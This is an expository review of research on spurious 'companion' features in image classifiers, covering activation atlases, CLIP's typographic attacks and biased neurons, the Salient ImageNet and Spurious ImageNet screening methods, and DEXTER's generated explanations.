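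In the atlas for a middle layer, one region shows beaches and water. Its cells support many sea animal categories, although the images show no animals. Another region shows people. Very few ImageNet categories are for people, but many ImageNet photographs include them. The cells in this region support categories of things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". This resembles the example of the arm and the dumbbell, but it involves many categories.

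To find features worth testing, Carter and colleagues compared pairs of similar categories and looked for cells that supported one much more than the other. They found a cell that supported "great white shark" much more than "grey whale", but it also supported "baseball". The cell seemed to respond to both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top prediction changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

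Something similar happened with "snorkel" and "scuba diver". A round, shiny, metallic shape supported "scuba diver" but also strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network was using its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks.

Noodles in an image supported "wok" over "frying pan". The researchers suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, but, as with the dumbbells, they reported no count.

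The researchers then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant category. The patches changed the prediction to the intended category in about two out of five photographs, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Since any patch hides part of the picture, they compared each with a patch of random noise. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, a companion post, reports that the noodle patch succeeded 45% of the time and some others up to 93%.

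Only some of these are companion features. Baseballs do not accompany sharks in photographs, but the network has a detector that responds to both stitching and teeth because they look alike. Carter and colleagues call this a "multi-use" feature. Noodles do accompany woks, and OpenAI singles them out as correlated with the right answer without being a cause of it. They fit the description of a shared feature, like the water jets of fireboats and fountains. An auditor who saw only the optimized images could easily confuse the two kinds of error. More photographs of noodles in frying pans would probably help with the noodle error, while fixing the baseball error requires a network that can distinguish stitching from teeth.

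The 45% success rate depends on how close the scores of the two categories were to begin with, as well as on the strength of the noodle feature. If noodles add 2 to the "wok" score and leave the "frying pan" score alone, the prediction changes only in photographs where "frying pan" was ahead by less than 2. The same noodles might almost never change a prediction from "teapot" to "wok". The noodles were also in a corner of the picture rather than in the pan, so the test shows that they can cause the error but not how often it would occur in ordinary photographs of food.

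Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison led to a working patch and that they had tested only one network. They thought a different approach would probably be better for finding patches systematically. But looking at the atlas had led them to these patches before they knew there was anything to look for.

### Written words and associated ideas in CLIP

Because CLIP learned from internet images and their accompanying text instead of fixed categories, its associations can be much looser than those of an ImageNet classifier. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of several CLIP image networks. For each neuron, they looked at optimized images, dataset examples, and the English words that activated it most when the text was rendered as images. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable,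 18% to mix unrelated things, and 6% not yet interpretable.

Many neurons each responded to one idea in several forms. The best-known one responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". A neuron for yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon", and a neuron for morning responds weakly to pictures of breakfast. According to the article's list of contributions, Goh and colleagues first noticed the Spider-Man neuron in its dataset examples rather than in optimized images.

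A single optimized image would struggle to show a spider, a costume and a word at once. The team therefore developed a version of the method that makes separate images for themes such as faces, text or buildings. It maximizes

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations in a lower layer, and f turns that list into the neuron's activation. The weights w come from a linear classifier that distinguishes images on the theme from other images. The gradient ∇f measures how much each lower-layer activation affects the neuron, so theme features that the neuron doesn't use count for little. But the objective still rewards the theme, so a face in an image made with the "face" theme is weaker evidence than a face that appears without that theme.

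Because the neurons responded strongly to writing, Goh and colleagues tested the effect of printing a word or symbol in the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They classified the photographs with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations, and counted a success only when the printing changed the top prediction to the target category.

| Text on the photograph | Target category | How the team found the text | Success |
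|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | searching category names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. It also hid parts of the object, but that can't explain why 95% of the photographs switched to one particular category out of 1,000.

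Of these cases, the third column of the table gives the best evidence for the value of inspection. The automatic search was limited to short category names, so it could find "shark" but not "meow" or the dollar signs. Those came from looking at neurons. For example, the neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to the words "price" and "cheap". The broader idea of attacking CLIP with text came instead from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP. He had noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once the team knew that it used text to classify images.

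It is less clear that all four are companion features. Many real bins have "trash" written on them, so the word could accompany the object much as an arm accompanies a dumbbell. The word "meow" is not usually written on cats, so that link presumably depends on captions, cartoons and other text on the internet, but the team did not trace it to particular training images.

Inspection also found associations that could harm people. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons*, the announcement of the work, lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It notes that developers may find many such biases hard to anticipate, which is a reason to use a method that doesn't start from a list of suspected biases.

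The researchers checked some of these associations using more than a single neuron. They compared the activations for pictures of words, after subtracting the average activations over 10,000 words. Apart from words that contain "terror", the closest word to "Terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

They also estimated which image neurons contribute most to phrases such as "I feel confident". The neurons for that phrase included one that detects overweight people, and those for "I feel accepted" included one for LGBT symbols. To check their estimates, they fed the network a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron for each phrase, and confirmed that the score for the emotion rose. This is causal evidence, but it covers only the top neuron for each phrase, and a test on a blank image doesn't show how often the association changes the result for a real photograph.

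### Boats with water and horses with grass

Tools for studying a network can also pick up companion features. A researcher can look for the concept "horse" in a network by collecting photographs with and without horses and fitting a direction in activation space that separates them. If most of the horses stand on grass, the direction may partly represent grass.

*Probing the Probes* tests this on a ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 photographs with each object and 50 without it. The standard method fits a linear classifier to the activations, so anything common in the photographs with the object can help the classifier. The alternative also uses outlines of the objects, and requires the direction to predict which positions in the layer's grid the object covers. Water beside a boat then counts as an example of "not boat". This explains why the optimized images showed less water with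 boats and less grass with horses when the researchers used outlines.

They then tested whether the visualizations matched how the directions behaved. They replaced the background of each test photograph with a random image that did not contain the concept, and measured how well each direction still detected the object, with 50% being chance.

| Direction | Ordinary photographs | Random backgrounds |
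|---|---|---|
| Without outlines | 83% | 55% |
| With outlines | 63% | 59% |

The advantage over guessing fell from 33 percentage points to 5 without outlines, and from 13 to 9 with them. Objects on random backgrounds look unnatural, which may itself lower accuracy, but the small drop with outlines suggests that this isn't the main reason. The result therefore supports what the optimized images had suggested. The directions trained with outlines produced cleaner images but were much worse at detecting objects in ordinary photographs.

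In a second experiment, the researchers trained directions without any examples of the concept. For "horse", they collected photographs that contained no horse but that the first direction classified as "horse". They then trained a new direction to separate these mistakes from other photographs without horses. Averaged over all 148 concepts, these new directions detected the real object 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the standard ones. Some of that success may come from features of the misclassified objects themselves, such as a cow's legs and fur, rather than from their surroundings, such as a field.

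For "car", the optimized images for both directions contained road and vegetation. The researchers removed what the two had in common:

v − (u · v)u

where v is the standard direction, u is the one trained on mistakes, and both have length 1. In the image for the remaining direction, the road and vegetation were far less prominent. This ties the scenery in the image to a specific part of the direction, which looking at the image alone could not do.

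The optimized images did not reveal every companion feature. The directions for "building" and some other concepts often relied on an upper corner of the photograph, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The researchers found this with attribution maps and report that the other visualization methods did not easily show it. The lack of a visible companion feature in an optimized image is therefore weak evidence that the direction has none.

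The results also concern the fitted directions, not the network's own class scores. If the image for a fitted "boat" direction shows water, the water may come from the 100 photographs the researchers used to fit the direction. ResNet-50's scores for its boat categories could depend on water more than the fitted direction does, or hardly at all.

### Frequency, strength and selection

Most of a unit's activations are much weaker than those an optimized image produces, and they can have a different cause. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated an "East Africa" neuron to different degrees, without knowing how strongly each image had activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. An auditor who looked only at the strongest activations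 would have concluded that the neuron responds to flags and country names, and missed the association with ethnicity, which matters more in ordinary photographs.

A unit can also look alarming but rarely affect the output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) measured each neuron's effect on the output through later attention layers. For any given neuron, the effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images. A companion feature could therefore be negligible in a general photo library, but a hospital or a shop might have a collection in which most images are of the kind that make up that 2%. A picture of what activates the neuron doesn't show which case applies.

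Looking at neurons one at a time can also miss things that the network represents. When the CLIP researchers at OpenAI ran their own photos through the model, it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. Yet they report that they never found a San Francisco neuron, or a simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction or in some more complicated structure.

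The published examples don't show how common companion features are, because researchers choose which examples to publish. The 2015 post says that visualization reveals this kind of problem "in some cases", without saying how many categories the researchers looked at. Carter and colleagues say that they cherry-picked some of their examples for brevity. Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 neurons, but to find out how many were interpretable, not how many had learned a harmful association. This doesn't make the published examples wrong, and the paste tests and printed words show that several of them affect predictions. But if a team looked at images for 1,000 categories and published the five strangest, readers would see much the same five pictures whether the network had five categories with companion features or 500. Only a count over all the categories could distinguish the two cases.

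## Screening every ImageNet class for companion features

Estimating how common companion features are means having people check every category, which is difficult mainly because of the labour involved. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer units and ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so there are about two million pairs of unit and category to judge. Two research groups reduced this to a manageable number, one to 5,000 judgements and the other to 10,000.

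### Salient ImageNet

Earlier researchers usually had to guess which companion features a classifier might have learned and pay people to label those features in many photographs. Singla and Feizi instead used the network's units as detectors and asked people only what each unit detected.

They took the units from a robust model, which is a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. For each training photograph x with label y, adversarial training first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed photograph:

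minimize, over the weights, the average of max loss(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here ‖δ‖ is the norm of the change. Singla and Feizi's model had r = 3. A change of norm 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, alters each value by less than 1% of its range.

An ordinary network responds strongly to fine noise, which is why feature visualization normally needs a prior. Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to it, so the optimizer can substantially raise an activation only by making changes a person can see. The images are then readable without a prior, so an auditor who sees an arm attached to a dumbbell can rule out the prior as its source.

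Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones. The one Neuhaus and colleagues used classified 57.4% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Few people would deploy such a model, so both groups were studying one network to learn about others. Their findings apply to other networks only if those networks learned the same companion features from the same photographs, which has to be tested separately.

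To choose units, Singla and Feizi computed an importance for each unit j and category k:

importance = wₖⱼ × the average of φⱼ(x) over the training photographs that the model assigned to k

A unit's importance is the average amount it adds to the class score, and the screening kept the five most important units for each class. An earlier method prioritized units that predicted the classifier's mistakes, but it would miss a companion feature that leads to correct answers, such as an arm in a collection where every dumbbell is pictured with one.

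Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each unit. One panel showed the five photographs that activated the unit most among those the model assigned to the category, with heatmaps of where the unit was active and copies that an optimizer had altered to activate it more. A second panel showed a definition of the category and three more photographs. The workers decided whether the unit's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as spurious if at least three of them chose a separate object or the background.

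The first round covered 232 categories, including those that several models classified best and worst. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, in 93 categories. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they judged all five units spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 categories, bringing the total to 630 spurious units out of 5,000, in 357 categories. Spurious units made up 14% of the first round and 12% of the second.

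A unit is labeled core or spurious separately for each category. One unit that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Similarly, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives the example of a flower unit that is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

Because five photographs are a small sample, other workers checked whether each unit kept the same focus over more of them. For 152 of the 160 spurious units in the first round, a majority of them saw the same focus in the photographs with the highest and lowest activations among the unit's top 65. In the extension, which used each unit's top 260, the focus stayed the same for 96% of core units but only 87% of spurious ones. The names given to companion units are therefore somewhat less reliable than those given to core units.

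Singla and Feizi also tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 used the same features, by adding mild noise to the regions where a unit was active. The network classified images of the class "drake" (male duck) correctly 95.4% of the time. Noise on any companion feature, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on some companion feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

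This is good evidence that ordinary networks use the companions, but it shows only that a duck is harder to recognise when the water around it is noisy. Neuhaus and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it can trigger the category by itself, and they object that this remains unclear.

### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful companion features. They also replaced single units with combinations of units, which they found by a method they call class-wise neural PCA. PCA, or principal component analysis, is a standard statistical method for finding the directions along which a set of data points differs most. For each category k, the method has four steps:

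1. For each of the category's training photographs, multiply every last-layer activation by its weight towards the category. The resulting list, ψₖ(x), has the entries wₖⱼφⱼ(x), and these add up to the class score apart from the constant bₖ.
2. Average these lists over the category's training photographs, and subtract the average ψ̄ₖ from each.
3. Apply PCA to the differences. The first direction, v₁, is the one along which the photographs vary most, v₂ is the one along which they vary most at a right angle to v₁, and so on.
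4. Compute how much each component adds to the class score of a photograph:

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ((ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ) · vₗ)

The dot product measures how far the photograph lies from the average along vₗ. The sum of the entries converts that distance into an amount of class score. If the entries of vₗ cancel out, photographs can differ greatly along that direction without any effect on the score. The class score is then exactly

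fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + the average score of the category's training photographs

so a component with α = 3 raises the score by 3 compared with an average training photograph of the category.

A hypothetical example shows why this can find companions that a ranking by importance misses. Suppose the "hummingbird" score depended on six units that vary independently. Five respond to parts of the bird, and each adds 2 to the score on average, with a variance of 1. The sixth responds to feeders, adding 6 in the 15% of photographs that show one and nothing in the rest.

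| | Average added to the score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five bird units | 2 | 1 |
| Feeder unit | 0.9 | 4.6 |

The feeder unit ranks last by importance, so a screen of the top five units would miss it. But it has by far the largest variance, so it forms the first principal component. That component has α = 5.1 for a photograph with a feeder and −0.9 for one without.

Something like this seems to have happened with the real category. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the robust model that Singla and Feizi had used. The five most important units for "hummingbird" responded most to similar groups of photographs, and none revealed the feeder. The top five components responded to more varied groups, and one revealed the feeder.

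Single units often duplicated each other. For "badger", three of the five units had the same five top photographs. Components duplicate each other less because they are at right angles to one another. Neuhaus and colleagues counted identical pairs of top photographs across a category's five units or components. The worst category had 28 pairs with units and 10 with components.

### From a grey image to a label

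To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues optimized an image for it, starting from a uniform grey image g:

z = g + arg max αₗ(g + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

The optimizer took 200 steps. The limit of 30 is ten times the radius in Singla and Feizi's adversarial training, but it is still small. In a 224 by 224 image, it allows every value to change by about 8% of the range, or a patch of about 35 by 35 pixels to change from grey to black or white. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the limit small because they had seen larger ones overactivate the units.

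Singla and Feizi altered photographs, whereas this optimization starts from a grey image. The difference is important because if the optimizer starts from a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, the result will show a feeder whether or not the unit responds to it. A grey image contains no feeder, so any feeder that appears must come from the network.

The optimized image also provides a first test of whether the companion feature is harmful. If the image shows a feeder without a bird and the model still classifies it as "hummingbird" with high probability, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction. The optimizer raises only α, which is one part of one class score, so it does not guarantee a high probability.

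Neuhaus and colleagues used that probability to choose which components to inspect. They made images for the 128 components with the largest variance in each category, and kept the ten whose images had the highest probability of belonging to the category. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each of the ten, together with the five training photographs with the highest α and attribution maps for all six pictures. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if it met three criteria:

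- the optimized image mainly showed something that does not belong to the category
- all five training photographs showed that same thing
- the attribution maps were mostly not on the object itself.

The initial screening took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked the candidates and removed the ones they disagreed with, which left 322 components in 230 categories (233 in the preprint).

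Salient ImageNet has almost twice as many spurious features, but its workers looked for any companion feature, while Neuhaus and colleagues counted only those that dominated an image generated from scratch. If their count is roughly right, a little under a quarter of ImageNet's categories have a companion feature that can trigger the category by itself, at least in this robust model.

### Hummingbirds, freight cars and fireboats

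The second component for "hummingbird" corresponds to the feeder. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs, and another 15% show part of one, which the third component detects. The optimized image for the second component shows a feeder and no bird, and the robust model gave it a "hummingbird" probability that rounds to 100%. The image's α was 9.7, higher than the 7.5 of the top training photograph.

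The model had also learned to recognize the bird itself. In five training photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues picked at random, α for the feeder component was between −1.0 and 2.2, and the model was at least 93% confident of "hummingbird" in all five. It treated the feeder as an additional sign of a hummingbird, so nothing looks wrong in an ordinary test.

They then found photographs of feeders with no hummingbird. The robust model assigned "hummingbird" a probability of 78% to 94% in ten of these photographs. In one of the ten, the feeder component had an α of 5.7, which multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" by about 300 compared with the component's average value.

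Some of the ten photographs show bees on a feeder, and the model still chose "hummingbird" over ImageNet's "bee" category. The feeder therefore causes both kinds of harm, because the model applies "hummingbird" to empty feeders and also to photographs that belong in "bee". The confusion with bees arises because feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers appear with both bees and hummingbirds.

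The first component for "freight car" corresponds to graffiti. For ten photographs of graffiti without a freight car, the model gave "freight car" a probability of 79% to 97%. It makes this error because ImageNet has no graffiti category, so little in the training data contradicts the association between graffiti and freight cars. The model extends "koala" to eucalyptus and other plants in the same way, but with lower probabilities of 36% to 74%.

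After training, the model still associated "fireboat" with water jets, even though the photographs of fountains contradict that association. It gave "fireboat" a probability of 53% to 84% in ten photographs of jets with no fireboat. In two of five random training photographs of real fireboats, the probability was only 12% and 2%, so the model sometimes scored a jet with no boat higher than a fireboat without much of a jet.

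### Photographs of the companion alone

To find such photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by their α for the component. From the top 625 that the robust model assigned to the category, they kept the pictures that didn't contain the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the category. The number of pictures left ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

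Many of the "hummingbird" pictures showed red flowers. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for more. The component evidently responds to flowers as well as feeders, so "bird feeder" is only a partial description.

Neuhaus and colleagues argue that the shared mistakes point to the training photographs as the cause, rather than to how any particular network was trained. The large number of pictures that fool all four classifiers supports this. But the researchers kept only pictures on which all four agreed, so the agreement doesn't show how often a photograph of an ordinary feeder fools a classifier.

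A smaller check in their appendix avoids this problem. They collected ten pictures each of feeders, canals with buildings, and American flags, without using any network to choose them. The robust model classified 6 of the feeders as "hummingbird", 8 of the canals as "gondola" and 7 of the flags as "flagpole". This result covers only the robust model and three strong companions.

For a larger test, they selected 100 of the 322 components, one per category, and collected 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the companion and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the category. These 7,500 photographs form the Spurious ImageNet dataset.

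"Dumbbell" is one of the 100 categories and one of 46 for which Salient ImageNet reports no companion feature. None of its 75 photographs contains a dumbbell, yet at least two classifiers predicted "dumbbell" for each. The 2015 post had no such test on real photographs, though this test used different networks and the companion feature is not necessarily the arm.

### How other classifiers score

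The Spurious ImageNet score is the chance that a classifier gives the category a higher probability for a random ImageNet test photograph of the object than for a random photograph of the companion alone. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC. A classifier that ignored the companion should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the probability does not separate the two groups. The table gives averages over the 100 categories for some of the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, and LAION-2B is a collection of captioned images from the internet.

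| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
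| ViT-L (transformer, CLIP) | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |

More accurate networks tend to score better, but the relationship is loose. ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 and scores 0.1 lower.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helps more clearly, improving ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910. A likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to distinguish the companion from the object. Networks trained on LAION-2B or other very large collections do no better than this.

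Neuhaus and colleagues say that networks lose part of the benefit when they are then trained on ordinary ImageNet. Most of the networks in their results did, but two Swin transformers improved, one from 0.820 to 0.898.

They found no clear difference between transformers and convolutional networks, the older type that scans an image with the same detectors at every position. Singla and colleagues did find a difference when they tested 42 networks on images with added noise. Their measure compares a network's accuracy when noise covers the object with its accuracy when noise covers everything else, and adjusts for how well the network tolerates noise in general. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, where a higher value means more reliance on the object.

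The two studies may not conflict, because they test different things. Noise in the background can impair a network that doesn't mistake the background for the object. Also, all four classifiers used to help choose the Spurious ImageNet photographs are convolutional, so the photographs fool convolutional networks in particular. A transformer that relied on companions just as much could get a better score, which might hide a real difference.

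A high score can also be misleading. For "quill", whose companion is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.93 but classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as "quill". The score depends only on whether photographs of quills get a higher probability for "quill" than photographs of handwriting do, so it can be high even when "quill" is the top prediction for handwriting. For "puck", the score was 0.69, and every photograph of the companion was classified as "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues think the classifier learned the players and the edge of the rink instead of the puck, which is tiny or invisible in most photographs.

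A later study, *Corner Cases* (2025), suggests that pucks are an extreme case of a general pattern. It varied the size, position and background of objects from ImageNet, and found that most pretrained networks relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre.

Researchers have since tested the 100 categories on models that answer questions about pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose 32 possible companions for each category, and measured how much better a model recognised the object in photographs where the companion was prominent than in those where it was not. For "American alligator", the largest gap was 24.7 percentage points for Llama 3.2 (with lily pads), 17.3 for GPT-4o-mini (with water) and 4.0 for Qwen2-VL (with turtles). For "indigo bunting", it was at most 6.7 in these three models. Each figure is the largest of 32 gaps, measured on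 groups of 50 photographs, so chance alone would produce some gap, but the larger ones are hard to explain by chance. They show that a companion helps a model recognise an object that is present, but not that it leads the model to report an object that is absent.

*Concept Regions Matter* tested CLIP and found that image backgrounds caused only a small fraction of its errors on the datasets examined, including ImageNet. In one such error, CLIP labelled a photograph "water ouzel", a bird, because of the surrounding water. However, ImageNet's standard test would miss most errors from category spread.

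### What the screen misses

A screen that uses a robust model can find only the companion features that model learned. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that not every network learns every correlation. They showed that many of the robust model's companion features also fool ordinary networks, but they did not show that the robust model had learned all the companion features that ordinary networks had. A feature made of fine detail, such as a faint watermark, seems the most likely to be missed, since adversarial training discourages a network from relying on it.

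Adversarial training can also change how much a network relies on the companions it does learn. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that in a linear model, reliance on companion features increased when training limited the total size of the adversarial change, as it did for Singla and Feizi's robust model. When training instead limited the change to each input value, reliance increased only if the companion feature was larger in scale than the core feature.

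A small calculation shows why. Suppose a core feature and a companion both equal 1 in photographs of the category, and a linear score gives them weights a and b, with a + b = 1. An adversary who can make a change of Euclidean length r can lower the score by r√(a² + b²). The drop is r if all the weight is on the core feature, but only 0.71r if the weight is split equally, so training favours the split. An adversary who can change each value by up to r can lower the score by r(|a| + |b|), which is r in both cases. But if the companion equals 2, a weight of ½ on the companion alone gives the same score, and the adversary can lower it by only r/2.

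Real networks show a similar effect, at least on the noise test, where adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that limiting the change to each value can reduce reliance on companions, for example when they are only moderately correlated with the category. The robust model could therefore exaggerate some companions and understate others. Photographs of the companion alone can expose an exaggeration, because ordinary classifiers will not assign them to the category. If the robust model understates a companion, the labeller may never see it.

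One alternative is to screen the network of interest directly, as Kang and colleagues do for vision transformers. They remove one of a photograph's 196 patches at a time and measure how the prediction changes, using validation photographs in which the object covers a limited part of the picture. This method doesn't require a robust model, but it gives results for patches in individual photographs, so someone still has to work out what the important patches have in common.

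Screening can also miss companion features because it examines only some of the components. In the constructed example, the feeder stood out because it appeared in 15% of the photographs. If it had appeared in 1%, its variance would have been 0.36, smaller than that of any bird unit. Real categories have far more components, and Neuhaus and colleagues made images for only 128 of 2,048 and looked at only ten. Singla and Feizi, whose cutoff was five units per category, found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first ones, and suggested that a thorough analysis may need more than five.

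Neural PCA can also miss a companion that is present in every photograph. If the feeder unit added 6 to the score of every hummingbird photograph, its contribution would have zero variance and would be entirely part of the average score, which the method sets aside. Mordvintsev and colleagues suspected that the dumbbell photographs had such a companion, though arms differ in size and position, so some variance would remain. Ranking by average importance would put such a unit first, so running both rankings on the same model would cover more cases than either alone.

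The labels also depend on the people who assign them. For "groom", four of Salient ImageNet's five units responded to nearly the same pictures, but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core, mostly by votes of three to two. Neuhaus and colleagues required two people to agree, which prevents some of these inconsistencies. But the second person saw only the candidates that the first had marked, so they could remove a false alarm but not add a companion that the first had overlooked in those 45 seconds.

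It is not always clear whether a feature is a companion or part of the class. The companion for "bookshop" in Spurious ImageNet is a storefront, and most bookshops have one. Classifying a shoe shop as a bookshop is an error, but it is debatable whether the storefront is separate from the category or a part of it that other shops share.

These judgements all concern things that a person can point to in a picture. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not work for signals without a location, such as gender or race. If a classifier had learned to associate an occupation with men, the heatmap might highlight a person, and a worker could reasonably label the unit as core.

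## Visualizations made with image generators and language models

The two screens of ImageNet relied on human judges and a robust model. Newer methods produce readable pictures for ordinary classifiers too. They use a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a realistic picture, and search for the description whose picture activates a unit most. Some then use a language model to summarise what the pictures have in common.

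### From pixels to prompts

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, look for

t* = arg max E[a(G(t, z))]

where t is the description in the numerical form that the generator receives, z is the random noise the generator starts from, G(t, z) is the picture, a is the unit's activation and E is the average over the noise. The generator acts as the prior, so the objective needs no penalty on unnatural images. The gradient of the activation runs back through the picture to t. The researchers drew new noise at every step, because a description optimized for one noise pattern no longer produced varied pictures.

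For CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the search for "bee" produced flowers without a bee, and the search for "dog sled" produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled. An earlier method, which searched the inputs of a generator trained on a fixed collection of images, still produced bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that such a generator can hide a companion feature because it can only produce the kinds of pictures it was trained on.

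They also tried to replace the human judges with a segmentation model. They generated ten pictures for each of a category's five most important units, and the model outlined the object in each picture. If the object covered more than a set share of the picture on average, they classed the unit as core, and otherwise as spurious. They compared the results with the workers' labels for 90 categories of Salient ImageNet. For living things, agreement was above 80% when the workers had marked all five units the same way. In categories with both core and spurious units, it fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

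Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the workers' labels, because a heatmap often covers several things at once. Their objective may also have contributed, because it rewarded the class score as well as the unit's activation, and the pictures for a category's five units may therefore have looked alike. Using a fixed share of the picture could also give inaccurate results for small objects such as pucks.

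*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) instead starts with attributes described in words. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, builds a hierarchy of candidate attributes for a domain, and a text-to-image model helps find those that explain a classifier's decisions. The method would presumably miss a companion feature that isn't in the hierarchy.

### How DEXTER finds words and writes a report

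The best t in DiffExplainer is a list of numbers that need not correspond to any words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words, so that a person can read the result. Their sentence has six blanks: "a picture of a … with … and …", and so on. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, receives the sentence with a list of 768 adjustable numbers in front of it. DEXTER optimizes only these numbers.
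2. BERT scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank. A procedure called Gumbel-softmax then picks one word per blank, at random but in favour of high scores, in a way that still lets a gradient through.
3. The generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
4. The classifier gives the picture a probability p of belonging to the target category. The loss is −log p.
5. The gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier, the generator and BERT, and shifts the 768 numbers slightly.

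The gradient was often too weak by the time it reached those numbers. DEXTER therefore records the word with the lowest average loss so far for each blank, and adds a second loss that rewards BERT for choosing it. Averaging prevents one picture with an unusually low loss from determining the word. With the second loss, sentences with six blanks triggered the intended category in 75% of pictures, compared with 12% without it. A search takes about ten minutes per category.

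To write a report, DEXTER collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the category. GPT-4o mini describes each in one sentence. A second instance of the same model reads the 50 sentences and the category's name, lists the attributes that the classifier seems to rely on, and then states whether the category is biased.

### DEXTER on 30 ImageNet categories

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the search on the robust ResNet-50 from Salient ImageNet. They used all 15 categories for which the workers had marked the top five units as spurious, and 15 randomly chosen categories for which the top five were all core. For each category, they generated 100 pictures from the final sentence and counted how many the classifier assigned to that category.

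| Source of the prompt | 15 spurious categories | 15 core categories |
|---|---|---|
| Category's name | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

DEXTER's sentences improved on the category name by 20 percentage points for the spurious categories, but barely at all for the core ones. The larger gain would be expected if the classifier needed more than the object in the spurious categories.

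However, a name can also fail because of the generator. "A picture of a space bar" succeeded 6% of the time, and "a picture of a puck" never did. Stable Diffusion could easily respond to the space bar prompt by drawing a cocktail bar in outer space. The test measures how well a sentence triggers a category, and a sentence can do that without naming the right companion.

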